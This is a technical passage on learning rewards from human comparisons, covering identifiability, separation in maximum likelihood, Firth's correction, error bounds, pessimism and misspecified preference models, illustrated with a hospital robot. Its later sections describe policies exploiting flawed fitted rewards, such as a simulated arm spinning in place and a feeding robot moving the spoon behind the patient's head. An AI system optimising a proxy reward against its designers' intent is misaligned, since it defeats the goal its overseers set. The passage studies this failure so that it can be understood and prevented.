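A labeller may have several objectives in mind, such as speed, safety and quiet. If the labeller adds them up before answering, ordinary comparisons reveal only the total, because any way of dividing w among the objectives predicts the same answers.

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, ask what more a labeller could reveal by also being able to call two trajectories equal or incomparable. In their model, clear preferences depend on the sum of the differences across objectives, and an answer of "incomparable" becomes more likely as those differences spread apart. They prove that sufficiently varied comparisons always determine the sum. The conflict between objectives is determined only up to a scale factor, and what else remains open depends on the number of objectives:

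- With two objectives, the comparisons cannot show which is which.
- With three or more, infinitely many different sets of objectives fit equally well.

For example, one trajectory might be 3 units better on speed and equal on safety and quiet. The same answers would also fit if it were 1 unit worse on speed and 2 units better on each of the other two. Both sets of differences sum to 3 and have the same spread, so the model gives them the same probabilities.

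This also takes more varied data. Fitting an ordinary linear reward with k features takes k linearly independent feature differences, but Drago and colleagues need at least k(k + 1)/2 distinct differences, or 55 instead of 10 when k = 10. The ambiguity doesn't affect a policy trained on the sum of the objectives, but anyone who later wants to put more weight on safety can't be sure which fitted objective is safety.

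### Scale and noise

Comparisons also can't separate how much the labeller cares from how noisy the answers are. Suppose the labeller's true weights are u and the random error in each judgement has scale s. The probability of preferring the first trajectory is then sigmoid(u·z/s), so the fit estimates u/s. A labeller who cares twice as much but is twice as noisy gives the same answers on average. The linear preference model sets s to 1, so the length of w measures how consistent the answers are, not how strongly the labeller feels. If two labellers have fitted weights of (1, 2) and (2, 4), we can't conclude that the second would be more upset by a close pass.

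### Answers that fit too well

Even when the feature differences span the whole space, the estimate may not be finite. Suppose progress is the only feature and the labeller sees ten pairs with z = 1, picking the rollout with more progress every time. The negative log-likelihood is 10 ln(1 + e^(−w)). It is 3.13 at w = 1, 0.07 at w = 5 and 0.0005 at w = 10, and it keeps falling towards zero as w grows, so no finite w minimises it. The ten answers still give a rough lower bound on w, though no upper bound. If w were below about 1.05, the labeller would have had less than a 5 percent chance of picking the rollout with more progress all ten times.

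Albert and Anderson (1984), in *On the existence of maximum likelihood estimates in logistic regression models*, worked out when the comparisons fix a single finite set of weights. Their conditions are simpler to state if we write every pair with the winner first, so that z is the winner's features minus the loser's.

- **Complete separation:** some w has w·z > 0 for every pair, so it predicts every answer correctly.
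- **Quasi-complete separation:** complete separation fails, but some w has w·z ≥ 0 for every pair and w·z > 0 for at least one.
- **Overlap:** neither holds, and the estimate is finite.

Under quasi-complete separation, some weights can still be finite. If the labeller prefers 10 metres more progress in 8 of 10 pairs and one metre more clearance in 10 of 10, the progress weight is 1.39 as before and the clearance weight is infinite.

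The comparisons fix a single finite weight vector w exactly when, for every direction v, there is at least one pair in which the labeller preferred the trajectory that scores lower under v, so that v·z < 0.

L. R. Ford found the equivalent condition for items with free scores in 1957. As Butler and Whelan put it, there must be no way to divide the items into two groups so that one group won every comparison between them. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates this as a graph with arrows from winners to losers, in which it must be possible to follow the arrows from every item to every other. A connected graph of comparisons is not enough, because a single unbeaten item violates Ford's condition even if it has been compared with all the others.

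Standard software can report a finite estimate when none exists. Kosmidis and Firth (2018), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, fitted the Bradley–Terry model to 262 basketball games from the start of the 2014–15 NBA season, when the Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of theirs. R's default routine gave Philadelphia a score of −19.24 relative to the San Antonio Spurs, with a standard error of 844.97 and no warning. The true estimate was minus infinity, and −19.24 was only the value at which the routine had stopped. Taken at face value, the standard error implied no evidence of a difference between Philadelphia and San Antonio, which had won 13 of its 17 games.

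Designers can check for complete separation with the linear program that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use for labellers who never make mistakes. Leaving ties aside, the program has a solution for a small enough margin exactly when the answers are completely separated. Maximum likelihood therefore has no finite estimate for the data that suit this method.

### When to expect separation

Separation is likely when effects are strong or data are scarce, as *An investigation of penalization and data augmentation to improve convergence* notes. Data are scarce in this sense when there are many features. If there are no more comparisons than features and the feature differences are linearly independent, some w fits any set of answers. With twice as many comparisons as features, the chance of separation is one half even if the labeller tosses a coin each time, provided the feature differences are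 in general position. If the features are the 8,192 entries of a language model's hidden state, that means 16,384 comparisons.

A simulated labeller that always picks the trajectory with the higher reward causes separation however many comparisons it answers, provided its reward is linear in the features. Its own weights predict every answer correctly, and doubling them always improves the likelihood. Experiments with such a labeller can therefore test whether a method recovers the direction of w, but not its length, because w has no true length in this setting. If maximum likelihood returns a finite w, no linear reward explains all the answers, so the feature list must be missing something. To test whether a method recovers both direction and length, researchers can have the simulated labeller draw its answers from the sigmoid instead.

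### Where gradient descent goes

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that when gradient descent runs on completely separated data, the length of w grows like the logarithm of the number of steps. The direction of w approaches that of the maximum-margin solution, which is the shortest w with w·z ≥ 1 for every pair, where z again puts the winner first. A pair's pull on w shrinks roughly like e^(−w·z), so as w grows, the pairs with the smallest w·z dominate the gradient and determine the final direction. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) extends the result to large constant step sizes.

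The approach is very slow. L falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps, but the error in the direction usually shrinks only like 1/log t. Suppose a labeller with true weights (1, 2), who never makes mistakes, answers ten pairs with z = (1, 0) and one with z = (0, 1). With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent started from zero gives:

| Steps | Weights | Progress worth giving up for a metre of clearance |
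|---|---|---|
| 100 | (4.6, 2.2) | 4.8 metres |
| 10,000 | (9.2, 6.9) | 7.5 metres |
| 1,000,000 | (13.8, 11.5) | 8.3 metres |
| Limit | direction (1, 1) | 10 metres |

The labeller's true figure is 20 metres. Every set of weights in the table predicts all eleven answers correctly, so the fitted trade-off depends on when the designers stop the optimiser. Running it longer doesn't recover the true figure, because the maximum-margin direction is only one of many that fit the answers. Soudry and colleagues add that other optimisers, such as the widely used Adam, can head in a different direction.

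### Remedies

Every remedy for separation adds information that the comparisons don't contain. The norm bound, the ridge penalty and the normal prior work as they did for the robot's 30 comparisons, but here they supply the whole scale of w. In the example with ten wins and z = 1, a norm bound of B gives w = B. A ridge penalty (λ/2)w² gives 1.63 when λ = 1 and 3.36 when λ = 0.1. A hundred wins with λ = 1 also give 3.36, so more answers of the same kind increase w without limit. As λ shrinks to zero, the direction of the ridge estimate also approaches the maximum-margin direction.

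Firth's correction maximises the log-likelihood plus half the logarithm of the determinant of H. The determinant shrinks towards zero as the weights go to infinity, which keeps the estimates finite. David Firth proposed it in 1993 to reduce the bias of maximum likelihood in small samples. With one feature and z = 1, it is equivalent to adding half a win and half a loss to the data, so the ten wins give w = ln(10.5/0.5) = 3.04. Another option is a Cauchy prior, which has heavier tails than the normal and so allows an occasional large weight. *Evaluation of logistic regression models and effect of covariates for case–control study* describes the version that Gelman and colleagues proposed for separated data, with centre 0 and scale 2.5.

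| Remedy | Estimated w | Predicted chance of picking the better rollout |
|---|---|---|
| None | infinite | 100% |
| Norm bound, B = 2 | 2.00 | 88% |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 1.63 | 84% |
| Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 3.36 | 97% |
| Firth's correction | 3.04 | 95% |
| Cauchy prior, scale 2.5 | 3.21 | 96% |

Firth's correction has no penalty strength to choose, and *Progression to the mean* (2026) notes that it doesn't depend on the units of the features. Switching from tens of metres to metres would therefore leave the robot's trade-off unchanged, but would change it under a ridge penalty. Kosmidis and Firth prove that the corrected estimate is always finite if the feature differences span the space. If they don't, the determinant is zero everywhere and the correction is useless, whereas a ridge penalty still gives an estimate, with zero along the flat direction. Kosmidis and Firth also warn that confidence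 intervals around the corrected estimate miss the true weights when those weights are large enough, whatever the intervals' nominal coverage.

The preference model has no intercept, so it avoids an objection to Firth's correction raised in *Performance of Firth-and logF-type penalized methods in risk prediction*. That paper criticises the correction for pulling the average predicted probability towards one half, and recommends a penalty that leaves the intercept alone. For large problems, *Conjugate priors and bias reduction for logistic regression models* (2022) offers an approximation that is easier to compute, which moves every recorded answer slightly towards one half and then runs an ordinary logistic regression. In the example, each answer of 1 becomes 0.955, and w is again 3.04.

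The designers could also collect comparisons until the separation disappears. In the simulations in *Bring More Data!*, this worked adequately but was less efficient than applying Firth's correction to the original data. If the labeller never made mistakes and the linear model were correct, the separation would never disappear, however many comparisons they collected.

For the robot, Firth's correction is a reasonable default when there are few features and the labeller is a person. With thousands of features, the determinant takes a lot of computation and the feature differences may not span the space, so a ridge penalty on rescaled features is more practical. Neither method gives a reliable scale when the answers are separated.

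### When the length of w matters

If the robot's policy maximises the expected value of w·Phi, only the direction of w matters, so an arbitrary scale does no harm unless the remedy has also distorted the direction.

The scale does matter if the designers penalise the policy for leaving a reference policy, which is common in training language models. The usual penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For responses to a single prompt, the best policy under this penalty gives each response a probability proportional to

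(its probability under the reference policy) × e^(w·Phi/β).

The length of w affects the trained policy, although any constant added to the reward cancels. If the reference policy produces two responses equally often, their fitted rewards differ by 1, and β = 1, the trained policy produces the better one 73 percent of the time. Doubling w raises this to 88 percent. The percentages in the table of remedies can be read the same way, so cutting the ridge penalty from 1 to 0.1 would reduce the share of worse responses from 16 to 3 percent. With no remedy, more steps of gradient descent on the reward would further weaken the penalty on the policy.

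Only the ratio w/β enters the formula, so developers can compensate for the length of w by tuning β after fitting the reward. They would have to retune β whenever a new round of comparisons changes that length, or rescale every fitted reward to a fixed spread before training. The scale also needs care if they add the fitted reward to one with its own units, such as a penalty for the robot's battery use.

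## How accurate the weights are, and what that means for the policy

The hospital robot's 30 comparisons gave weights of about (0.99, 0.28). Another 30 answers from the same labeller would have given different weights, and with a handful of features this variation is easy to calculate. It is harder to tell how much error the policy can tolerate, because policy training favours the trajectories that the fitted reward overrates.

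### Standard errors

With many comparisons, the maximum likelihood estimate is approximately normal around the true weights, and the inverse of the information matrix H gives its variances and covariances. At the fitted weights, p(1 − p) is 0.197, 0.221 and 0.245 for the three kinds of comparison, so

H = [4.18, −2.21; −2.21, 4.66] and H⁻¹ = [0.319, 0.151; 0.151, 0.286].

The standard errors are the square roots of the diagonal entries of H⁻¹, about 0.56 for progress and 0.54 for clearance. The usual 95 percent intervals extend about two standard errors either side of each estimate, from −0.1 to 2.1 for progress and −0.8 to 1.3 for clearance. Both intervals include zero, so 30 answers aren't enough to establish firmly that the labeller cares about either feature.

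The trade-off between clearance and progress is no more certain. In the fit, a metre of clearance is worth 2.9 metres of progress, but the same calculation does not rule out 20 metres, or a labeller who dislikes an extra metre of clearance as much as losing 10 metres of progress. Standard errors are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so with the same mix of pairs the designers would need roughly 400 comparisons to distinguish a clearance weight of 0.28 from zero.

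H⁻¹ also gives the standard error of any predicted gap in reward, which is √(z′H⁻¹z) for a feature difference z. The standard error is 0.55 for z = (1, −1), which the labeller judged ten times, and 0.95 for z = (1, 1), which has the same length but was never judged. The errors in the two weights tend to have the same sign, so they partly cancel in the difference between the weights and add up in their sum.

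These figures assume that the linear preference model is right and the answers are independent. They are also unreliable when the data are nearly separable, as with Philadelphia's standard error of 845.

### A guarantee for any number of comparisons

Zhu and colleagues prove a bound that does not rely on large samples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

√((ŵ − w)′(S + λI)(ŵ − w)) ≤ C√(κ²(d + ln(1/δ))/n + λB²).

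The symbols are:

- ŵ is the estimate and w the true weights, both of length at most B.
- S is the average of zz′ over the n comparisons, and I is the identity matrix.
- d is the number of features.
- κ (kappa) is the nonlinearity constant, the largest possible value of 1/(p(1 − p)).
- λ is any positive number. It can be zero if the feature differences span the space.
- C is a fixed number that the paper does not work out.

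The left side is easiest to interpret when λ = 0, where it is the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward gap, w·z, over the pairs that the labeller compared. The bound therefore does not directly limit the error on other pairs.

The proof, again with λ = 0, has three steps:

1. Inside the norm bound, every p(1 − p) is at least 1/κ. The average negative log-likelihood therefore curves upwards by at least 1/κ times S, and moving from w to ŵ raises it by at least (ŵ − w)′S(ŵ − w)/(2κ), apart from the effect of its slope at w.
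2. The estimate minimises the likelihood loss, so the loss at ŵ cannot exceed the loss at w. The slope at w must cancel the rise from the curvature.
3. That slope is the average of (p − y)z, which is pure noise with mean zero. Measured on the scale that S sets, its squared size is at most a multiple of (d + ln(1/δ))/n, because each of the d directions contributes noise of order 1/n. A small slope can cancel only a small rise, so ŵ must be close to w.

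In the robot's data, S = [2/3, −1/3; −1/3, 2/3]. The same bound on the left side allows an error √3 times as large along (1, 1) as along (1, −1), which matches the ratio of the standard errors. If all the early routes run through empty corridors, S is zero in the clearance direction. The bound then limits the clearance error only through λB², which adds nothing useful to the designers' initial norm bound.

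The bound is too loose to use as a numerical estimate of the error. For the robot with B = 2 and δ = 0.05, its right side is 7.7 even if C = 1, while the standard errors imply a typical error of 0.55 on the same measure. Any two weight vectors allowed by the norm bound are within 4 of each other on that measure, so with 30 comparisons the guarantee doesn't narrow the weights any further. The guarantee is useful for showing how the error depends on n, d and κ.

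If the fit also changes Phi, as when a developer trains a whole neural network, the corresponding bound is weaker. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound with an extra term that depends on how sharply the reward curves in its parameters and does not shrink with more comparisons. They leave open whether a better proof could remove this term.

### The nonlinearity constant

Nearly certain answers reveal little about the weights, and kappa measures this effect at its worst. Its smallest possible value is 4, and it grows roughly like e^(w·z):

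| Largest w·z | Preference probability | κ | Steps to reach it at 0.05 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5 | 20 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 100 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 200 |

The last column shows why long trajectories are a problem. A small but steady advantage per step adds up to a large gap in total reward. Doubling a trajectory from 100 to 200 steps multiplies κ by almost 150, and because the number of comparisons needed for the same guarantee grows with κ², that number rises more than 20,000-fold. Comparing short segments helps, but averaging the features instead of summing them doesn't, because the weights must grow to compensate and w·z stays the same.

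Papers disagree about the largest possible w·z. If every Phi has length at most L, the difference z between two of them can have length 2L, so w·z can reach 2LB. *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses this limit. Zhu and colleagues state their main bound with LB, but their proof uses 2LB. When LB = 5, κ is 150 with a limit of LB and 22,000 with a limit of 2LB, so anyone comparing two guarantees should check whether L limits Phi or z. If L limits the features of a single step, the limit for trajectories of T steps is 2TLB.

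Li and colleagues also measured κ while training a reward model on top of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 4,096 features and single responses instead of long trajectories. It was about 172 ± 85. A κ of 172 corresponds to a largest w·z of about 5, or a preference probability of 99.4 percent.

The bound of Zhu and colleagues assumes every comparison is as uninformative as possible. In the robot's data, 1/(p(1 − p)) ranged only from 4.1 to 5.1, whereas κ is 19 when B = 2. Li and colleagues avoid much of this looseness by measuring the error with H, which accounts for how informative each comparison was. Ignoring logarithms, their bound on that error is proportional to √d and does not contain κ. In the measure that ignores informativeness, their bound is proportional to √(κd) instead of κ√d. With κ = 172, this cuts the error bound by a factor of 13 and the comparisons needed by a factor of 172.

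The improved bound applies to a one-pass estimator, not to the maximum likelihood estimate. The proof requires a large starting term on the diagonal of H, similar to a ridge penalty. For two features with Phi no longer than 1 and B = 2, this term is about 1,600, while the robot's 30 comparisons add less than 5. Standard errors remain the better guide to how large the error is.

In related problems that measure loss as a difference in probability, researchers have moved κ into terms that matter less as data accumulate. Li and colleagues believe, but do not prove, that √κ has to stay when the loss is a difference in reward, because large differences in reward can correspond to nearly identical probabilities. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) addresses the same exponential factor in online training by changing which responses the labeller compares.

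### Why good weights can give a bad policy

It is tempting to reason as follows:

1. As comparisons accumulate, the fitted weights approach the true weights.
2. So the fitted reward gap between any two policies approaches the true gap.
3. If every fitted gap is nearly right, the policy with the highest fitted reward is nearly the best one.
4. So training on the fitted reward, with no allowance for its uncertainty, eventually produces a nearly optimal policy.

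The claim about gaps and the best policy is sound. If every gap is right to within 0.1, the chosen policy loses at most 0.1. The weights also converge, but the bound only limits their error on average over the pairs that the labeller compared. The argument fails when it extends this to any two policies, because a policy can depend on a direction of w that the comparisons barely cover, and the error in that direction can be large even when the average is small.

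Zhu and colleagues show this with a problem in which the agent takes a single action, chosen from four. The true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9). The labeller makes n comparisons, all between actions 1 and 2 except for one between actions 2 and 3.

| Action | Phi | True reward | Fitted reward if the single answer is a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 |
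| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.10 |

Action 4 is the best. More comparisons of actions 1 and 2 make the estimate of the second weight more precise, but the only evidence about the first weight is the single comparison of actions 2 and 3. The labeller wrongly picks action 2 in that comparison with probability sigmoid(−1), or 27 percent. If that happens, the fitted first weight becomes as large as the norm bound allows, which gives the fitted rewards in the table for large n and B = 2. The greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest fitted reward, then chooses action 1 and loses 1.0.

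More comparisons of actions 1 and 2 never correct this. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at least 0.1 for every n above 1, and it approaches about 0.27 as n grows. Their appendix covers n above 500, but a direct calculation gives the same result for smaller n. The error bound still holds and looks reassuring. With 500 comparisons, an error of 2.4 in the first weight adds only about 0.1 to the root-mean-square error, because only one pair in 500 depends on that weight.

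They also simulated the example 100 times for each of several values of n between 10 and 500. The weights converged under the measure used in the bound, but the greedy policy stayed poor. They connect this to an effect that Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed in language models in 2022, where the true reward first rises and then falls as training pushes the fitted reward higher.

The example is extreme, since sensible designers would compare actions 2 and 3 more than once. With 11 comparisons, the chance that action 2 wins most of them drops from 27 to 5 percent. If the pair keeps a fixed share of the dataset, the loss shrinks to zero as the data grows, and greedy use of the estimate is fine. But designers with thousands of features can't easily see which directions have had only one comparison, and training a policy hard on the fitted reward is likely to push it in those directions.

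*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) defends greedy use of the estimate when the learner keeps collecting comparisons. It also notes that greedy policies take less computation than those that add a bonus for uncertainty. This defence is consistent with the four-action example, because the data there are fixed. A robot that wrongly preferred action 1 would soon gather evidence of the mistake if it had the labeller compare that action with action 4.

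### Pessimism

When no more comparisons are available, the designers can mark down policies whose value is uncertain. Pessimism scores a policy by the lowest value consistent with the uncertainty in the weights. Write u for the average Phi of the policy's trajectories minus some fixed reference features. The version of Zhu and colleagues gives the policy the score

ŵ·u − f√(u′(S + λI)⁻¹u),

where f is the right side of their error bound, and chooses the policy with the highest score. The part subtracted is the most by which ŵ·u could exceed the true w·u if the error bound holds. The square root is the coverage term. It is small when the feature differences already compared span the direction u, and large when they don't.

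Li and colleagues replace S with the information matrix. Apart from the starting term, √(u′H⁻¹u) is simply the standard error of the predicted gain ŵ·u, so this version subtracts a multiple of the standard error. For the robot, with its usual route as the reference, subtracting one standard error gives:

| Change from the usual route | Fitted gain | Standard error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 metres more progress | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
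| 10 metres more progress, one metre less clearance | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| 10 metres more progress, one metre more clearance | 1.28 | 0.95 | 0.32 |

The greedy choice is the route that improves both features. The pessimistic choice is the route that improves only progress, because the labeller never judged the two improvements together and the clearance weight might be negative. If the labeller does value clearance, as most people would, the pessimistic choice is worse than the greedy one. Subtracting two standard errors makes all three scores negative, and the robot stays on its usual route.

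In return, the designers get a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy loses at most

2f√(u*′(S + λI)⁻¹u*)

compared with the best policy, where u* is the u of the best policy. The proof is short. If the true weights lie within the error bound, no policy's score exceeds its true value. The chosen policy has the highest score, so its true value is at least the best policy's score. The loss is therefore no more than the gap between the best policy's true value and its score, which is at most twice the part subtracted.

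This guarantee requires good coverage of only the best policy. Greedy training also needs good coverage of the policy it ends up choosing, which nobody knows in advance. The same proof works with any other policy in place of the best one, so the chosen policy does nearly as well as every policy that the comparisons cover well. Designers who can pick the pairs can control the coverage term directly, and the active method of Li and colleagues has a guarantee without that term.

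Suppose that the reference in the four-action problem is action 3 and that pessimism subtracts two standard errors. After 10,000 comparisons of actions 1 and 2 and the one mistaken answer, the scores of the four actions are −3.5, −3.6, 0 and 0.06, so the pessimistic policy correctly chooses action 4. After only 100 comparisons, subtracting two standard errors from a fitted reward of 0.1 for action 4 would give a negative score. The pessimistic policy would then choose action 3, which is only 0.1 worse than action 4.

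### Choosing the reference

The reference features don't affect how policies rank by fitted reward, but they change the coverage term. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two actions whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The only feature difference is (0, 1) or its negative, so the comparisons give no information about the first weight, which isn't needed to rank the two actions. Without a reference, the coverage term for (1, 1) grows without limit as λ shrinks, but with (1, 0) as the reference it is at most 1.

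Their rule of thumb is to use the feature vector that appears most often in the data. This works badly in their own four-action problem, where action 2 takes part in every comparison and so becomes the reference. After 10,000 comparisons, the score of action 1 is 0.06, because the labeller has compared it with action 2 many times. Actions 3 and 4 differ from action 2 in the first feature, whose weight is poorly known, so their scores are far below zero even when the single answer was correct. The pessimistic policy therefore chooses action 1 every time and loses 1.0, whereas the greedy policy loses that much only 27 percent of the time.

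This doesn't violate the guarantee, since the best action has poor coverage relative to action 2. If the reference is the average Phi of a policy that the designers could use, that policy's score is zero, so the chosen policy is very likely at least as good. This holds here, since action 1 is slightly better than action 2. The sensible reference is therefore a policy already known to behave well, such as the robot's current route if the ward staff are happy with it, rather than whatever the labeller saw most.

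### How much better could another method do?

In the worst case, no method can do much better than pessimism. Zhu and colleagues consider all problems with more than six features (d), enough comparisons (n), and a coverage term of at most Λ, where Λ is at least 2. For any method, at least one of these problems produces a loss of at least a constant times Λ√(d/n). The guarantee for pessimism depends on coverage, features and comparisons in the same way, so no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor across the whole class. The lower bound doesn't contain κ, which is why Li and colleagues could still improve the guarantee's dependence on κ.

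Pessimism can be hard to apply. With a neural network, the designers can't compute the score exactly. For data in which labellers compare single actions by their long-run consequences, Zhu and colleagues could not construct a pessimistic method with a guarantee and left the problem open. They suggest that the KL penalty in language-model training is a rough substitute for pessimism, because it keeps the policy close to responses like those in the data.

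A KL penalty is much less selective, because it discourages every departure from the reference policy, including those the comparisons support. It can also be too weak. In the four-action problem after a mistaken answer, if the reference policy chooses all actions equally often and β = 1, the trained policy still takes actions 1 and 2 about 80 percent of the time.

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* compares two ways of training with a KL penalty. One fits a linear reward first, and the other, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward. The paper derives loss bounds for both. The bound for fitting a reward depends on the number of reward features, and the bound for the direct method depends on the number of policy parameters. It concludes that fitting a reward first has the advantage when data are scarce, particularly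 if the reward needs far fewer features than the policy. The robot is such a case because its reward has two features, while its policy must handle every corridor in the hospital.

### Learning only from stored trajectories

To score a policy that runs for many steps, the designers need to know its average Phi. Zhu and colleagues' guarantee for trajectories assumes that the designers know how the world responds to each action and can calculate this average. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) drops this assumption. Its learner has n pairs of trajectories from one existing policy, with one preference for each pair, and cannot try out any actions.

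The method alternates between evaluating the policy and improving it. The evaluation step fits a reward function and a value function, which predicts the total reward still to come from each state and action. This pair is fitted to make the current policy score poorly relative to the stored behaviour, with penalties for predicting the labeller's answers badly and for values that are inconsistent from one step to the next. The improvement step then shifts the policy towards actions with higher values.

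Ren and Xie prove that, for runs of T steps with rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the loss is at most of order

T²√(c/n),

ignoring logarithms and a factor that depends on the preference model. Here c measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all steps, states and actions, between how often the best policy takes an action in a state and how often the stored policy did. To bring the loss below ε, the learner needs on the order of T⁴c/ε² pairs, so doubling the length of the runs multiplies the requirement by 16. The proof also requires that the candidate rewards include the true one and that the class of value functions is rich enough to represent a one-step look-ahead from any of its members.

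Coverage of single steps is enough, even though the labeller judges only whole trajectories. Suppose that at each of 20 steps the best policy takes the correct one of two actions, while the stored policy chooses between them at random. The stored data contain each correct action half the time, so c = 2, but only about one trajectory in a million is correct at every step. Because the reward is a sum over steps, the learner can combine evidence from trajectories that are each partly correct. In the proof, the mismatch between the two policies therefore multiplies the squared error by Tc, which is 40 here, instead of by a million.

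Having only one label per trajectory can still increase the number of trajectories needed. Ren and Xie show that if the learner receives a noisy numerical score for each whole run, some problems require on the order of T⁴/ε² trajectories, even with two actions, a deterministic environment and c at most 2. When the learner receives the reward at every step, the corresponding lower bound is T³/ε². The T⁴ lower bound applies to scores, not comparisons, but the guarantee for comparisons has the same leading dependence on T and c.

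The factor for the preference model can raise the number of pairs required by that guarantee much further. If g is the labeller's sensitivity, so that g times the gap in total reward plays the role of w·z, the number of pairs is multiplied by 1 + 2κ/g². When g = 1, the largest gap is T and κ grows like e^T, so the multiplier is about 44,000 for 10 steps and nearly a billion for 20. If the labeller is less sensitive to each step in longer runs, so that gT stays fixed, κ stops growing, but 1/g² still adds a factor of T² and the requirement grows like T⁶. These are upper limits, and the real requirement may be far lower because pairs with similar total rewards would remain informative, but the theorem guarantees that comparing whole trajectories is efficient only when κ is moderate.

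The result also depends on the labeller adding up rewards. Ren and Xie consider a task in which a run succeeds only if every step does, and the learner sees only whether the run succeeded. Even with c no greater than 2, any learner may need on the order of 2^T trajectories, because almost every stored run fails and a failure doesn't show which step caused it. For 30 steps, bringing the expected loss below one eighth can take more than 268 million trajectories. If a hospital labeller rejects any run with even one near-collision, their judgments may be closer to this case than to a weighted sum.

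## What the fit returns when the preference model is wrong

If a labeller rejects every delivery with a near-collision, no weights on progress and clearance can reproduce their answers. Maximum likelihood usually still gives an estimate, and more comparisons make it more precise, but the value it approaches depends on which pairs the designers sampled. Two teams that sample different pairs could study the same labeller, fit the weights correctly and end up with robots that behave differently.

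### Best-fitting weights under a wrong model

Let q be the labeller's true probability of preferring the first trajectory in a pair. As comparisons accumulate, the estimate approaches the weights that minimise the average of

−[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

over the sampled pairs, where p = sigmoid(w·z) as before. These are the best-fitting weights. At the minimum, the average of (p − q)z is zero. If the model is right, the true weights make p equal to q for every pair, so the average is zero whatever pairs the designers choose. If the model is wrong, the errors p − q only cancel out across the sample, and a different mix of pairs needs different weights to make them cancel.

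Suppose the robot's only feature is its speed, x, and the labeller's true utility is 2x − x², so the labeller likes speed 1 best and speeds 0 and 2 equally. In every pair below, the faster run comes first and z = 1.

| Pairs compared | Labeller picks the faster run | Best-fitting w | Speed the robot then chooses, from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed 1 with speed 0 | 73% | 1 | 2 |
| Speed 2 with speed 1 | 27% | −1 | 0 |
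| Equal mixture | 50% | 0 | any |
| Nine of the first kind to one of the second | 68% | 0.78 | 2 |

More data doesn't help. With 10,000 comparisons in the equal mixture, the standard error of w is about 0.02, so the designers would be very confident that the labeller doesn't care about speed.

Statisticians have studied the same effect in ordinary regression. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) explains that analysts usually treat the inputs as fixed because their distribution doesn't affect the parameters, which is true only if the model is right. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) adds that a wrong model can look right over a narrow range of inputs, where a straight line approximates a curve well. If the robot's early rollouts all have speeds between 0 and 0.2, a linear reward will fit the answers almost perfectly.

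Designers who know which pairs matter can reweight the ones they have. *Data-Adaptive Integration with External Summary Data for Outcome Mean Estimation* (2025) describes the standard correction, which multiplies each observation's loss by how common it is in the target population relative to the sample. In the nine-to-one dataset, weights of 5/9 and 5 would change the estimate from 0.78 to 0, the value for an equal mixture. The reward would still be wrong, and reweighting cannot make up for pairs missing from the dataset.

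### Missing and nonlinear features

The fit fails in the speed example because the utility is curved. Adding x² as a feature fixes this. The two kinds of pair then have feature differences z = (1, 1) and z = (1, 3), and weights of (2, −1) reproduce both probabilities exactly.

A missing feature does less harm if it varies independently of the others, because it then acts like extra randomness in the answers and mainly shortens w. Suppose the labeller's true weight on progress is 1, but they also dislike noise, which the designers don't record. If noise shifts the reward gap by 2 in either direction with equal chance, the labeller picks the run with 10 metres more progress 95 percent of the time in half the pairs and 27 percent of the time in the rest. The average is 61 percent, which gives a fitted weight of 0.45 instead of 1.

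A missing feature is a more serious problem if it is correlated with one on the list. Suppose the robot has driven fast only in empty corridors, so faster runs also kept further from people. If the list includes speed but not distance from people, the fit will give speed a positive weight even when the labeller cares only about distance. The trained policy then drives fast everywhere, including past people, so faster runs no longer keep further from them.

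### Causal confusion

Researchers call this kind of mistake causal confusion. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied it in simulated robots. They trained an expert policy on the true reward and mixed in varying amounts of random action to produce 324 trajectories. A simulated labeller used the true reward to compare all 52,326 possible pairs. They then fitted a small neural network to these comparisons and trained a policy on the fitted reward.

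| Task | Held-out answers predicted correctly | Success with the fitted reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the patient from the front. The signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth therefore predicted the answers about as well as the distance did, and the trained robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, fast joint movement was correlated with slightly higher reward, and the trained arm spun in place. Under the fitted reward, this spinning policy scored 45 and the policy trained on the true reward scored 3, so the problem was in the fitted reward rather than the policy training.

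Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint angles and velocities greatly improved performance on the reaching task. It didn't help on the feeding task, where the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the reward depends on. When Tien and colleagues instead hid the food's location, the success rate at feeding fell from 97 percent to 4 percent. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 percent of the time without the food's location, so only the reward model needed it.

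They also collected new data over 50 rounds. In each round, they sampled ten trajectories from the latest policy, labelled them against each other and the old ones, and continued training. The fitted reward still predicted held-out answers well, but the policies still performed badly.

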